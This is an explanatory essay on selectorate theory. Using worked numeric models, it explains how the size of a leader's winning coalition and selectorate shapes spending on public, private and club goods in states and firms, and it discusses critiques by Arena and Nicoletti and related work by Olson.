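# Coalition size and the provision of public goods in states, firms and AI developers

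## What are a selectorate, a winning coalition and a public good?

Selectorate theory is a political science account of how leaders spend money to stay in power. Its central claim is that the number of people whose support a leader needs largely determines what the leader buys. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Alastair Smith developed the theory around 2000 with governments in mind. Its terms apply to any organisation with a leader whom others can remove, including firms such as AI developers.

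Suppose two rulers each have $1.2 billion to spend this year. One governs because he has the backing of a dozen generals who together command the army. The other governs because twelve million voters preferred her to her opponent. If each ruler divides the money equally among the people who keep them in office, each general gets $100 million and each voter gets $100. Either ruler could instead build a water system that would supply everyone in the country, including the generals and voters. The two rulers have different incentives when making this choice, even if neither is a better person than the other.

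### The leader and the people around the leader

The leader is the person or small team that controls the budget and wants to keep controlling it. This applies to selfless leaders as well as selfish ones because, as Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) point out in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, a politician has to hold office before pursuing any other political end. Leaders can use whatever they don't need to spend on staying in power for their own purposes, whether a palace or a cause.

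The population, N, is everyone subject to the leader's decisions. The selectorate, S, is the part of the population with some chance of taking part in choosing or removing the leader. The winning coalition, W, or "coalition" for short, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Each letter stands for both the group and its size. People in the population but outside the selectorate are the disenfranchised.

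The criteria for belonging to the selectorate vary from place to place. Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, list lineage, special skill or knowledge, wealth, gender and age among the typical ones. Belonging to the selectorate gives a person only a chance of joining the winning coalition. According to Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001), in *Political Competition and Economic Growth*, coalition members share in whatever private rewards the leader gives out, and they can bring the leader down by defecting to a rival if the leader cannot quickly replace them.

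In a military junta, the selectorate is the officers senior enough to install or remove a head of government, and the winning coalition is as many of them as it takes to keep the army from rebelling. Both groups are small, though the country may have many millions of people. If twenty officers have enough rank to matter and the head of the junta needs the support of eleven, S is 20 and W is 11.

When Richard I of England died on 6 April 1199, there were three candidates for the throne. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues count 197 barons and the pope as having a say in the choice, so the size of the selectorate, S, was 198. The size of the winning coalition, W, is less certain. A bare majority would have been 100, but a claimant backed by the right barons might have needed fewer.

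In a one-party state, it is unclear whether the selectorate is the party or the whole country. Susan Shirk, a political scientist who studies China, puts the membership of the Chinese Communist Party in 1988 at 47.75 million, less than 5 percent of the population, in her chapter of Lieberthal and Lampton (1992), *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China*. Most members had ordinary jobs and gave the party part of their time. Rivals at the top competed for the backing of central and provincial officials in the party's Central Committee, so the winning coalition was very small compared with the party. In their 2002 article, the theorists say that party membership is what lets a person in a single-party system aspire to make and break leaders, which would limit China's selectorate to party members. In their 2001 essay, they count nearly the entire electorate of the Soviet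 Union, because almost any Soviet citizen had a chance, however tiny, of rising to prominence. The phrase "some chance", read literally, favours the wider count.

In an electoral democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the voting rules fix the size of the winning coalition. Bill Clinton won the American presidency in 1992 with about 43 percent of the vote, against 38 percent for George Bush in the theorists' figures. The theorists allow his coalition to be counted either as all of his voters or as only the number he needed to pass Bush. The smaller count is closer to the definition, since he could have won without the rest. Under some rules, the winning coalition can be much smaller than half the electorate. Where two parties contest single-member districts, a prime minister needs a little over half the seats, and winning each seat requires a little over half the votes in that district.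 A party can therefore win with the support of about a quarter of all voters if they are spread across districts in the right way.

Constitutions are a poor guide to W. Iraq under Saddam Hussein had universal adult suffrage and therefore a large selectorate, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify his coalition as the Republican Guard and his own kinsmen. India is their milder example. In many constituencies there, a local patron could deliver a bloc of votes, so a party leader had to satisfy the patrons rather than the voters. This is why the theorists avoid treating W and S as new names for democracy and dictatorship. They leave a free press and independent courts out of the definitions because they want to ask whether a large coalition brings such things about, and including them would settle that question by definition.

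A shareholder company fits the same scheme, though imperfectly. The chief executive is the leader. Shareholders elect the directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive, so the shareholders are the selectorate. The coalition is whichever shareholders hold enough votes to keep a board that supports the chief executive. Votes are usually counted per share rather than per person, so W can be a few investment funds, or one founder with more than half the votes. N includes staff, customers and anyone else affected by the company's decisions, most of whom have no vote. Firms also have features that states lack, such as shareholders' freedom to sell their shares and leave.

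### Why a replaceable supporter is a loyal one

The loyalty norm is W divided by S, which gives the chance that a member of the present coalition would also belong to a challenger's coalition. In the imaginary junta it is 11 out of 20, a little better than even. An officer tempted to back a rival general can reason that the rival will also need eleven officers and will have only twenty to choose from.

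Now suppose the head of the junta founds a mass party and opens his government to any of its 48 million members, but still needs the support of only eleven people. The chance that any one of the current eleven would be in the next coalition drops to about one in four million. Their pay and their power to bring him down together are unchanged, but far more people could now replace them. A challenger will promise a great deal to anyone who defects, but once in office he can choose new supporters, and nobody knows in advance whom he will prefer. Members of a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate therefore stay loyal because they know they are easy to replace.

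The vocabulary is confusing because a low loyalty norm goes with strong loyalty. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also call W/S the "risk" that a defector faces, although it is the defector's chance of getting into the winning coalition. The risk of exclusion is 1 − W/S.

Coalitions of very different sizes can also have the same ratio. If 100 of the 198 electors of 1199 were enough, the loyalty norm in medieval England was about one half, which is also the theorists' estimate for a modern democracy. A baron and a voter would then be equally likely to be in the next coalition, but the baron would share the king's favours with 99 others, while the voter would share the government's with millions. W and W/S therefore have to be distinguished, because W determines how many people the leader must satisfy and W/S determines how readily any of them would leave.

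### What a leader can buy

A public good is one that nobody in the population can be kept from enjoying and that one person's use does not use up. Defence against invasion is the standard example. An army that holds the border protects the ruler's enemies as well as his friends, and protecting one more person makes nobody else less safe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' 2001 essay also lists property rights, individual liberties, the rule of law, public health and education. Some of these fit the definition loosely, since a school, for example, can turn a pupil away, but they come close enough for the theory's purposes when a government offers them to everyone.

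A private good is a reward that goes only to chosen people and is divided among them. If two officials split a kickback on a state contract, for example, each gets half. The theorists' other examples include monopolies that the state grants to a favoured trader, jobs for relatives, and personal protection from the law. Cash is the purest case, since a dollar given to one supporter cannot also go to another.

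Economists use the term "club good" for something between a public and a private good, which members can share without using it up but from which outsiders can be excluded. One example is a confidential news bulletin that circulates only among party officials. Adding another official to the mailing list takes nothing from the others, and the general public never sees a copy. Basic selectorate theory includes only public and private goods, which is enough for many purposes, but plenty of what real organisations provide to their insiders is neither.

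Nearly all actual policies mix public and private goods. An air-defence system protects everyone, but the contract to build it also enriches the contractor. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues note that how much of the money becomes a private reward depends on whether the government opens the contract to bidding or gives it to a crony. They also cite the political scientist Robert Bates, who described how many African governments used farm policy. A state marketing board bought every farmer's crop at a fixed price, usually below the world price. To keep farmers planting, the government then offered cheap loans, subsidised fertiliser and seed, and access to irrigation. A higher crop price would also have supported agriculture, but it would have reached every producer, whatever his politics. With loans and subsidies, officials could choose which farmers benefited, which let a ruler reward his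 friends.

A leader can also spend money on coercive capacity, which is the staff, equipment and information needed to detect, deter and punish opposition. Gallagher and Hanson describe authoritarian rule as a balance of carrots, which win loyalty or at least acquiescence, and sticks, which make it harder or riskier to act together against the ruler. Public, private and club goods are all carrots, because they make supporting the leader more rewarding. Leaders can use coercion even against people far outside the selectorate.

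Ordinary parts of a state supply coercion. In his introduction to the 1992 volume on China, Kenneth Lieberthal groups together the public security system, the judicial system, the prison and forced-labour administration, and the intelligence and counterintelligence units. He lists separately the bureaucracies that kept dossiers on individuals and could influence their careers through what they recorded. The people who run such bodies have to be paid, and some of them may belong to the coalition, as Iraq's Republican Guard did. A pay rise for the guard is then both a private good and an investment in coercion.

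### Where the theory comes from

The idea that politicians gather only as much support as they need is older than the word "selectorate". William Riker, an American political scientist, gave it a mathematical form in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962). Anthony Downs had earlier argued that parties try to win as many votes as they can. Riker answered that parties want to win and must give something up to attract votes, so a rational politician stops seeking more once victory is safe. His size principle holds that players form coalitions just large enough to win. He derived it for games of three or more rational players in which one side's gain is another's loss, the players can pay one another for support, and everyone has full information.

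For example, suppose that the parties in a 100-seat parliament hold 40, 26, 25, 5 and 4 seats, and that partners in government divide the spoils in proportion to their seats. Any two of the three largest parties have a majority together. The party with 26 seats would get 39 percent of the spoils by joining the largest party, but 51 percent by joining the party with 25. The party with 25 seats would get 38 percent with the largest party, but 49 percent with the party that has 26. So these two form a government with 51 seats, and the largest party goes into opposition.

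Like Riker, selectorate theorists assume that leaders are reluctant to pay for supporters they don't need. Riker asked who would end up in the winning group when the prize already existed, whereas selectorate theorists ask how a leader will spend the budget, given the group size that a country's institutions require.

The term "selectorate" comes from the study of China. *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance* (Hanson and Gallagher 2012) traces the concept to Shirk's 1993 book on the politics of Chinese economic reform, for which she interviewed high-level officials and reconstructed how particular decisions were made. Her selectorate was a body of officials whose own preferences mattered a great deal to her account. In the general theory, the members all have the same preferences, and the selectorate is described only by its size.

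The first formal version of the theory, *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 1999), used the sizes of the selectorate and the winning coalition to explain patterns in how democracies and autocracies fight, including the rarity of wars between democracies. The essay of 2001 and the article of 2002 applied the same model to economic growth and public spending. The four then set out the whole theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), a book about why leaders who bring peace and prosperity so often lose office while leaders who preside over corruption and misery keep it.

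## Why would a leader with few essential supporters neglect public goods?

Rewarding supporters privately is cheap when a leader needs only a few, but becomes expensive as their number grows. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues illustrate this with a pool of $1,000, enough to provide a public good worth $20 to each person in society. A leader who needs ten supporters can instead give them $100 each, which they will prefer. If the leader needs a hundred supporters, each would get only $10, so they will prefer the public good. The preference switches at fifty supporters, regardless of the country's population.

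This illustration leaves out the leader's rival. Leaders rarely have to spend everything they control. They have to make an offer that their supporters like at least as much as the best one a challenger could credibly make, and they keep what is left. What a leader buys and how much she keeps therefore depend on the challenger's best offer.

### A leader and a challenger with the same budget

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita's lecture notes, *Institutions, Incentives, and Power*, present a short version of the model. A leader and a challenger each propose a way to spend the same budget, R. Either can spend p on one public good that is worth 1 to each of the N citizens, so society gains from buying it whenever N is greater than p. Either can also give a private reward, x, to each of the W members of a winning coalition. The leader keeps any money she doesn't spend.

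Once the leader and the challenger have made their offers, each member of the selectorate backs whichever offer is worth more to them. The leader falls if even one member of her coalition defects to the challenger, and much of the argument depends on this rule.

The leader and her challenger control the same money, but the leader can make more credible promises. If she wins, her coalition stays as it is, and its members can count on their rewards. If the challenger wins, each member of the selectorate has only a W/S chance of a place in his new coalition, a ratio called the loyalty norm.

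If a challenger spends the whole budget on private rewards, each member of his coalition will get R/W. A person deciding whether to back him has a W/S chance of being a member, so the offer is worth W/S × R/W, or R/S. Coalition size cancels out because a smaller coalition means a larger reward but a proportionally smaller chance of getting it. If he buys the public good and spends the rest on private rewards, the offer is worth (R − p)/S + 1. The 1 is the value of the public good, which everyone gets whether or not he picks them. He therefore does better with the public good whenever p is less than S.

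The leader makes the same comparison without the odds. If she spends an amount Δ on private rewards alone, each coalition member gets Δ/W. If she instead buys the public good and spends the rest on private rewards, each member gets (Δ − p)/W + 1, which is more only if p is less than W.

Since W is smaller than S, there is a range of prices at which the challenger would offer the public good and the leader would not. This difference comes from their positions rather than their characters. The challenger relies on public goods because nobody can count on his promises of private rewards. If he took office and settled on a coalition, he would start to behave as the leader does.

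### What the leader has to spend

The leader survives if her offer matches the challenger's. (Strictly, hers must be slightly better, but the sums below leave out this difference.) How much this costs her depends on which range the price of the public good is in.

If p is greater than S, neither the leader nor the challenger buys the public good. The challenger's offer is worth R/S to each person, and the leader has to pay that amount to W people, so she spends (W/S) × R.

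If p lies between W and S, the challenger offers the public good and the leader doesn't. The challenger's offer is worth (R − p)/S + 1. The leader has to match all of it in private rewards, including the 1 that the public good would have supplied, so she spends (W/S) × (R − p) + W.

If p is less than W, both of them buy the public good. It is worth 1 to each supporter, and the leader adds a payment of (R − p)/S to each, so she spends (W/S) × (R − p) + p in total.

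The last two formulas differ only in their final term, which is W if the leader skips the public good and has to compensate her W supporters for its absence, and p if she buys it. She chooses whichever cost is smaller, and neither cost depends on how the choice affects the other N − W people.

For example, a country has 1,000 people, 500 of whom belong to the selectorate. Its budget is 1,000 and the public good costs 100. Since 100 is less than 500, the challenger offers the public good, and his offer is worth 900/500 + 1, or 2.8, to each member of the selectorate.

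A leader who needs 20 supporters pays each of them 2.8 in private rewards. This costs her 56, and she keeps 944. If she bought the public good, she could cut each supporter's private reward to 1.8, saving 20 in all, but the good would cost her 100. Her spending would rise from 56 to 136.

A leader who needs 200 supporters faces the same challenger. Paying each of them 2.8 privately would cost her 560. If she buys the public good for 100, she needs to pay each supporter only 1.8 more, or 360 in total. She spends 460 and keeps 540.

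A coalition member gets 2.8 in both countries, while an outsider gets nothing in the first and 1 in the second. The first leader does not buy the public good, although it is worth 1,000 to the population and costs 100. The total that everyone receives, including the leader's savings, is 1,000 in the first country and 1,900 in the second, and the difference of 900 is the net value of the public good.

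The 980 outsiders in the first country would together gain 980 from a purchase that would leave the leader 80 worse off, which is more than enough to compensate her. But they have nothing to bargain with, because they cannot remove her and, in this version of the model, cannot pay her.

The leader starts providing the public good when her coalition reaches 100. Each additional supporter costs her 2.8 below that size and 1.8 above it. A leader with 99 essential supporters and a leader with 101 keep almost the same amount of money (about 723 and 718), but the total that everyone receives, including the leader's savings, is 900 higher under the second. In a more realistic version, with many public goods at different prices, the change would be gradual, and the leader would add more expensive goods one after another as the coalition grew.

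Even a large coalition doesn't guarantee every public good worth having. At a price of 600, the public good would still be worth more than its price to a population of 1,000, but neither the leader nor the challenger would offer it. A leader counts only what a public good is worth to her coalition, and a challenger counts only what it is worth to the selectorate, which here has 500 members.

### What a larger selectorate changes

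Suppose the country expands the selectorate from 500 people to 900, but the leader still has to satisfy only the same number of them. The challenger's offer is now worth 900/900 + 1 = 2.

| Coalition (W) | Selectorate (S) | Public good? | Leader spends | Leader keeps | Each coalition member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | No | 56 | 944 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 200 | 500 | Yes | 460 | 540 | 2.8 | 1 |
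| 20 | 900 | No | 40 | 960 | 2 | 0 |
| 200 | 900 | Yes | 300 | 700 | 2 | 1 |

The wider selectorate leaves outsiders exactly where they were. Its effect is to take money from coalition members and give it to the leader, because each member is now less likely to find a place under a challenger and will settle for less. The leader with 200 supporters gains 160 from a reform that looks, on its face, like an extension of political rights. (The closing summary of *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* lists the leader's rents as falling when S grows. That must be a slip, since by the formulas in the same notes she spends less and keeps more.)

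In the simple model, the coalition's size (W) alone determines whether the leader provides the public good, while W and the selectorate's size (S) together determine how much she keeps. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that a leader does best with a tiny coalition inside an enormous selectorate, as under universal suffrage with rigged elections.

### The full model

*The Logic of Political Survival*, the theorists' 2003 book, uses a richer model in which the leader chooses what amount of public goods to buy, not just whether to buy a single one. Each extra unit is worth a little less than the one before, so a leader with a small coalition still buys some public goods. The theory therefore predicts the mix of public and private goods.

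The budget also becomes more realistic. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, write it, building on the book, as

R + N r φ(g) ≥ p g + W z

The right side is the leader's spending on g units of public goods at price p and z units of private goods for each of W supporters. W works as the price of private goods, since giving every supporter one more unit costs W units of money. The left side is the money she has available. R is now only the money that comes in without any effort from the citizens, such as oil revenue or foreign aid. The rest is tax, where r is the tax rate and φ(g) is what each of the N residents produces. Output rises with g because healthy, informed and mobile people produce more. The extra tax can therefore cover part of a public good's price, which gives even a leader with very few supporters some reason to provide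 it.

The other large change is that the contest repeats. A new challenger appears in every round, and supporters weigh future rewards as well as present ones. The model also includes each leader's personal affinities, meaning the people she would rather work with for reasons of friendship or outlook. Everyone knows the present leader's affinities because her coalition already consists of the people she likes best. Supporters are uncertain about a challenger because his affinities come to light only after he takes power.

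The challenger has to lure away at least one member of the present coalition. He can offer her a share of the entire budget in the first round, and she can be sure of getting it, because he needs her to win. After that he will choose the people he likes, and her chance of being one of them is W/S. Write v(m) for what a coalition member gets in a round when the leader spends m as effectively as possible, and u(m) for what an outsider gets, which is only the public part. Let δ be the weight people put on the next round compared with this one. Leaving affinities aside, the condition that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues derive for a supporter to be just willing to stay can be rearranged as

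v(m) = (1 − δ) v(R) + δ [ (W/S) v(m) + (1 − W/S) u(m) ]

The left side is a supporter's payoff from staying loyal, and the right side is the payoff from defecting, which brings one round of lavish rewards and then only a chance of more. The leader chooses the spending level m that makes the two sides equal.

In the simple example, when δ is 0.9, the leader of 20 has to spend about 104 a round and the leader of 200 about 241. When δ is 0.5, the figures are about 510 and 663. As before, only the leader of 200 buys the public good. The more people care about the future, the less their leader has to do for them, because a patient supporter will not risk losing her place for good to gain a single windfall. Many theories of cooperation treat patience as something that helps people get good behaviour out of one another, and the theorists point out that theirs implies the opposite.

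This argument depends on supporters trusting the leader to keep them. Zeilberger (2024), in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, points to the purges of Stalin, Mao and Idi Amin and considers the case where coalition members are as unsure of their future under the present leader as under a challenger. The leader then loses her advantage and has to match the challenger's offer in full, so her surplus falls to zero.

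In the simple example, a leader with a coalition of 20 who might reshuffle it at any moment can promise a place in it only with probability W/S, just like her rival. She would have to spend all 1,000, and she would buy the public good because its price of 100 is less than S. Zeilberger likewise finds that equal uncertainty raises both public and private spending, but she admits that the prediction about public goods fits poorly with the records of Stalin and Amin. She suggests, as one possible explanation, that their potential challengers were too weak to make a credible offer. She also deduces, perhaps more plausibly, that coalition members who expect to survive a purge may tolerate it, since a leader whom nobody trusts has to pay the survivors more.

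### What the theory predicts

The condition above implies that as W rises, the leader has to spend more of the budget, and a larger share of that spending goes to public goods. As S rises with W held fixed, she spends less. She keeps the rest of the budget for her own purposes, and these rents are greatest when she has few essential supporters and a huge pool of replacements.

The same logic applies to taxes in an extension of the model. A leader with a small coalition sets taxes to maximize revenue, because she can exempt or compensate the few supporters whom high taxes would hurt. A leader whose coalition includes most taxpayers would be taking money from the people whose support she needs, so she keeps taxes low and funds only the public goods that they value more than the money they pay for them.

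Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect more corruption where coalitions are small, for three reasons. Rooting out corruption is itself a public good, so a leader with a small coalition gains little from it. Letting supporters take bribes is a convenient way to reward them privately, especially where the state is bad at collecting taxes. The leader can also steal more herself.

The model supports predictions about tenure less firmly, because in its equilibrium the leader never loses office. The theorists add the hypothesis that leaders keep their unspent money in reserve and use it to hold on to supporters when something goes wrong. If so, the leaders with the largest rents should last longest. The theorists also drop the assumption that a new leader's affinities become known immediately. An autocrat's supporters may take years to become sure that he will keep them, so his risk of removal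 should be high at first and then fall. A leader with a large coalition competes mainly by providing public goods, where incumbency helps little, so her risk should stay high. According to Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, democratic leaders last about half as long in office as autocrats.

Members of a small coalition share the leader's interest in keeping it small, because each new member dilutes their rewards. Past a certain size, they gain from further growth, because it improves their odds of a place under a successor faster than it reduces their private goods. The leader then has to work harder to keep their support. The theorists suggest that this is how a royal court that once helped its king keep outsiders out could end up pressing him to let more people in.

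Raising W stops helping, however, once W passes half of the selectorate. Under the deposition rule in the repeated game, a challenger must assemble W supporters of his own to take over. If S is 500 and W is 450, the leader can survive by keeping 51 people, since that leaves a challenger with at most 449. She then spends as though her coalition had 51 members, and in the example she would stop buying the public good. A demanding supermajority rule can therefore make a leader answer to a small group that blocks all change, even though the rule appears to make her answer to nearly everyone.

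### Does a public good buy anybody's support?

Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, agree that coalition size matters, but they deny that the theory's core assumptions imply that a leader with a large coalition will provide public goods. They argue that the prediction depends on a few peculiar modelling choices that those assumptions do not justify. One reason to doubt the link is that a supporter, by definition, gets a public good whether or not she backs the leader who provides it. In a large selectorate, the good therefore gives no individual a reason to back that leader.

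Whether this is damaging depends on how a supporter chooses. She might compare the two offers as packages and back the better one, as people do in the lecture-note model. The deposition rule makes that comparison reasonable, because one defection topples the leader, so each coalition member's choice determines which package everybody gets. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use the same rule. Under it, a supporter who defects from a leader who provides clean water gives up the clean water, unless the challenger offers it too.

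Alternatively, she might ask what her own choice will change. If the leader will almost certainly survive without her, she will almost certainly have the clean water whether or not she defects. But defecting puts her private reward at risk, assuming that the leader can tell who defected and cut them off.

One more symbol is enough to add this to the worked example. Let π be the chance that a single supporter's defection would bring the leader down. A loyal supporter gets x + g, where x is her private reward and g is 1 if the leader provides the public good and 0 if she doesn't. A defector gets the challenger's 2.8 with probability π. Otherwise the leader survives, and the defector gets only g. The supporter stays loyal if

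x + g ≥ 2.8π + (1 − π) g

which simplifies to x + πg ≥ 2.8π. A unit of private reward now counts in full, and the public good counts only for π. Buying the public good lets the leader cut her private payments by πW in total rather than by W, so she buys it only if p is less than πW.

If π is 1, this is the original result. With 200 supporters and a price of 100, the leader buys the public good only if each supporter thinks her own defection would more likely than not bring down the government. No voter in a national election can believe that about her own vote.

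The argument is much stronger for club goods. Suppose that the leader can supply one at a cost of 100 for each unit of benefit, and can withhold it from anyone who does not back her. Giving each of her W supporters one unit of private reward costs W, while giving them all one unit of the club good costs 100 however many there are. The club good is therefore cheaper once she needs more than 100 supporters. The value of π does not affect this result, because a defector would lose either kind of reward. Arena and Nicoletti likewise conclude that leaders of more inclusive regimes may be more likely to provide club goods, and their revised version of the theory still emphasises the size of the winning coalition.

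In the original example, each of the 800 citizens outside a coalition of 200 received a benefit worth 1. If the leader provides a club good instead, they get nothing, just as they did when the coalition had 20 members.

The objection does not, however, weaken the claim that leaders with small coalitions neglect public goods. With 20 supporters and a price of 100, the leader would not buy the public good even if every supporter were decisive, and lowering π makes her even less willing. Arena and Nicoletti do cast doubt on the remedy, since it no longer follows that making a leader depend on more people will get her to provide public goods.

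### What a defender can answer

The theorists could reply that each supporter is decisive. In their equilibrium the leader recruits exactly W people, because extra supporters cost money, and everyone outside the coalition sides with the challenger, so the leader loses office if even one member defects. This is believable for a junta of eleven officers but much less so for an electorate, where no party knows beforehand exactly how many votes it will get and a sensible one aims for a margin. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conjecture that if a challenger did not have to assemble W supporters of his own, leaders would recruit more people than they needed, in which case no single member would be decisive.

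There is a better reply, which turns on what the leader can observe. The sum above assumed that she can spot a defector and cut off her private reward. Under a secret ballot she can't. A voter who quietly deserts a leader who survives anyway keeps both the public good and her private reward. Her condition for staying loyal becomes

x + g ≥ 2.8π + (1 − π)(x + g)

which reduces to x + g ≥ 2.8 for any π above zero. The probability drops out, and the original rule returns: the leader buys the public good if p is less than W. Private rewards turn out to have the same weakness as public ones when nobody can check who earned them. So the objection bites only where a leader can make rewards depend on support, and the secret ballot exists to prevent precisely that.

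If π is one in a million, the voter's stake in her own choice is one millionth of the difference between the two packages, so even a slight inconvenience or personal liking will outweigh it. The result then holds only if voters take the comparison seriously for some other reason, such as a sense of duty or the habit of judging a government by its record. Many people plainly do vote this way, but a theory that explains leaders and their cronies by self-interest alone would then need something else to explain voters.

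Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, two of the theory's founders, have offered a self-interested account of voting in large electorates. *Pivotal Patronage* (2009) describes a party that promises benefits to whichever precinct gives it the most support. The party only has to see the vote count for each precinct, not individual ballots. A voter with no realistic chance of deciding the national result may still affect whether her own precinct comes first, which gives her a reason to back the party. They develop the idea in *Contingent Prize Allocation and Pivotal Voting* (2011) and find that this influence over which precinct gets the benefits tends to dominate the choice of whom to vote for.

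The mechanism is an ingenious account of why people vote, but it doesn't help to defend the prediction about public goods. Neighbours in the winning precinct share a clinic or a paved road, but the party can withhold it from everyone else, so it is much closer to a club good than to a public good. By the authors' own account, the mechanism also works when voters dislike the party's policies, and a party that can win this way has less reason to care whether its policies serve the public as a whole. Counting votes by precinct is also enough to let a party tie rewards to support again, despite the secret ballot.

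If a leader can tell even roughly who supports her, perhaps only by neighbourhood, the model does not explain why she would pay for a benefit that also reaches her opponents when a similar one limited to her supporters would cost the same. If countries with large coalitions do provide more public goods, as the theorists' statistical tests suggest, the reason may be something other than buying individual loyalty. It is also possible that some of the goods those tests count as public are limited to supporters.

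## When does a small coalition still pay for goods that everyone enjoys?

In the simple selectorate model, a leader buys a public good only if its price is lower than the number of people in her coalition. That rule assumes that every supporter values the good equally, that the good earns the leader nothing, and that any supporter could take another's place. If one of these assumptions fails, a small coalition may have good reason to pay for something that everyone enjoys.

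### One member who gains more than the good costs

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson asked when people who share an interest will act on it. His most favourable case was the privileged group, whose members, according to the study notes on Wikisum, would gain more from a public good than it would cost them to provide it alone. If the good costs p and is worth vᵢ to member i, somebody will pay for it as long as vᵢ is greater than p for at least one member.

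Suppose a levee costs 100 and would prevent 1,000 worth of flood damage. If five farmers own equal shares of the land behind it, each would save 200, and any of them would gain by building it alone. If fifty farmers own equal shares, each would save only 20, and none would gain by building it alone. But if one of the fifty owns 15 percent of the land, she would save 150, so she would build the levee and protect the other forty-nine farmers' land even if they paid nothing.

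Small groups can also share the work more easily. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, gives the example of hunter-gatherer bands, which usually have 50 to 100 people and so only a few families. Each family can see whether the others are helping to keep the peace and can make its own help depend on theirs. In a society of a million, anyone who contributes bears the full burden and gets about a millionth of the benefit. Olson knows of no large society that has established order through an agreement among its individual members.

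A group is privileged when somebody in it has a large enough stake, and the number of people is only a rough guide to whether anyone does. Dividing the land among more farmers made each farmer's gain smaller, because the total damage stayed the same. But some public goods, such as weather forecasts, are worth as much to each person however many others use them. A sailor is just as willing to pay for a forecast alone when a thousand others hear it as when ten do.

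Olson argues that small groups are better at providing public goods, while selectorate theory predicts that leaders with large coalitions provide more of them. The two arguments are about different decisions. Olson's farmers pay with their own money, so each can hope that someone else will pay instead. A leader in the selectorate model already has the money. She does not ask her supporters to contribute, so they cannot free-ride on one another. She only compares the cost of a public good with the cost of keeping them happy in other ways.

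In the earlier example, the leader with 200 supporters buys a public good costing 100, but the leader with 20 does not. None of the 200 would buy it alone, and they might never raise the money together. But if one of the 20 gains 150 from the good, she will buy it herself if she can afford it, and everyone else in the country will benefit. Small groups are therefore better at contributing to public goods themselves, even though a large coalition is better at getting a leader to pay for them.

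### A ruler with a stake in the whole economy

Voluntary contributions from the rich can hardly explain how kings kept order among millions of subjects. Olson found an explanation while reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed the people in his territory, as other warlords did, but he also used his army to suppress bandits and defeated the sizeable force of a roving bandit known as White Wolf. Most of his subjects apparently much preferred him to the bandits. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, but one who settles down can collect more over the years by taking only part of what people produce, keeping other thieves away and paying for whatever makes his subjects more productive.

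Olson says that such a ruler has an encompassing interest, a stake in the whole society's output large enough that he gains from paying for public goods. McGuire and Olson (1996) formalized the idea in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*.

Let Y(g) be the country's output when the ruler spends g on public goods, and let s be the share of output that he takes. His net income is

sY(g) − g

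If a ruler takes a share s of output and spends g on public goods, one more unit of spending adds Y′(g) to output and sY′(g) to his revenue. That unit costs him 1, so he keeps spending until sY′(g) = 1, or Y′(g) = 1/s. In Olson's example, a ruler who takes a third of output stops when his last dollar raises national income by three dollars. Everyone together would gain from further spending until the last dollar raised national income by only one dollar.

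Suppose that output is 1,000 + 60√g, where g is the ruler's spending on public goods, so that one more unit of spending adds about 30/√g. A ruler who takes a third of output gets 10/√g of this, so he stops when g is 100, where another unit would return only what he spends on it. Spending 100 raises output by 600, of which he collects 200 and his subjects keep 400. The best level for the whole country is 900, which would raise output by 1,800, but the ruler will not spend that much because he would collect only 600.

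This calculation does not include the number of people the ruler has to please, so he could depend on nobody and still spend 100. The full selectorate model combines the same incentive with the need to satisfy a coalition.

Olson's autocrat sets the tax rate that brings in the most revenue. If that rate is one-third, the last dollar he collects reduces national income by three dollars. He loses a dollar of tax on the missing income, so he breaks even. A ruling majority that earns a third of the national income would lose that dollar and another dollar of its own earnings, so it prefers a lower tax rate. McGuire and Olson prove that a majority with a large enough share of market income would take nothing for itself and would provide the ideal amount of public goods.

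A few people can have as large a stake in the economy as a majority. Suppose the ruler in the example governs on behalf of a dozen families whose earnings after tax make up another third of output. The ruler and the families together receive two-thirds of any increase in output, so they gain from spending 400 on public goods instead of 100. A group with a tiny stake has little reason to care about the rest of the economy. Olson estimates that a typical American lobby represents less than 1 percent of the country's earning capacity. Such a group gains from diverting another dollar to itself unless doing so costs society more than about a hundred dollars.

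Larger coalitions usually own more of the economy, so Olson's account and selectorate theory often lead to the same prediction. The two theories differ most clearly over a rich oligarchy, which Olson would expect to fund productive public goods even if it has very few members.

But an encompassing interest gives a ruler a reason to pay for a public good only if it raises his income. The lecture notes *Public production goods and excess tax burden* point out that in McGuire and Olson's model the public good has only a productive role. Roads, courts and epidemic control easily fit that role, but care for people who will never work again does not, however much they or their families value it.

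The ruler must also expect to stay in power long enough to recover the investment. If a road costs 100 and adds 30 a year to output, a ruler who takes a third of that output in tax will need ten years to recover the cost, even ignoring interest. A ruler who expects a coup within five years will not build it. Olson argues that a ruler with a short enough horizon goes back to behaving like a roving bandit, seizing any asset worth more than the tax he expects to collect from it.

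A patient ruler is good for his subjects, whereas the previous section found that patient supporters let a leader do less for them. Leaders with small coalitions tend to stay in office longer, so a secure autocrat may have an advantage over an elected leader on this point. Olson answers that investors in a stable democracy can rely on its courts and rules of succession whoever is in office, while under an autocrat they have only his word. He accepts that a strong dictator with good policies can produce very fast growth, but says it lasts for only one or two dictators.

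In the original model, which held the supply of labour constant, governments that take more for themselves ordinarily provide fewer public goods. McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, lets people choose how much to work. Heavy taxation can then shrink the economy so much that a ruler invests more in public capital than a government that takes less would, to recover part of the lost revenue. His subjects may therefore be worse off even though they have more public goods, such as roads.

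### When an elite switches from taking to providing

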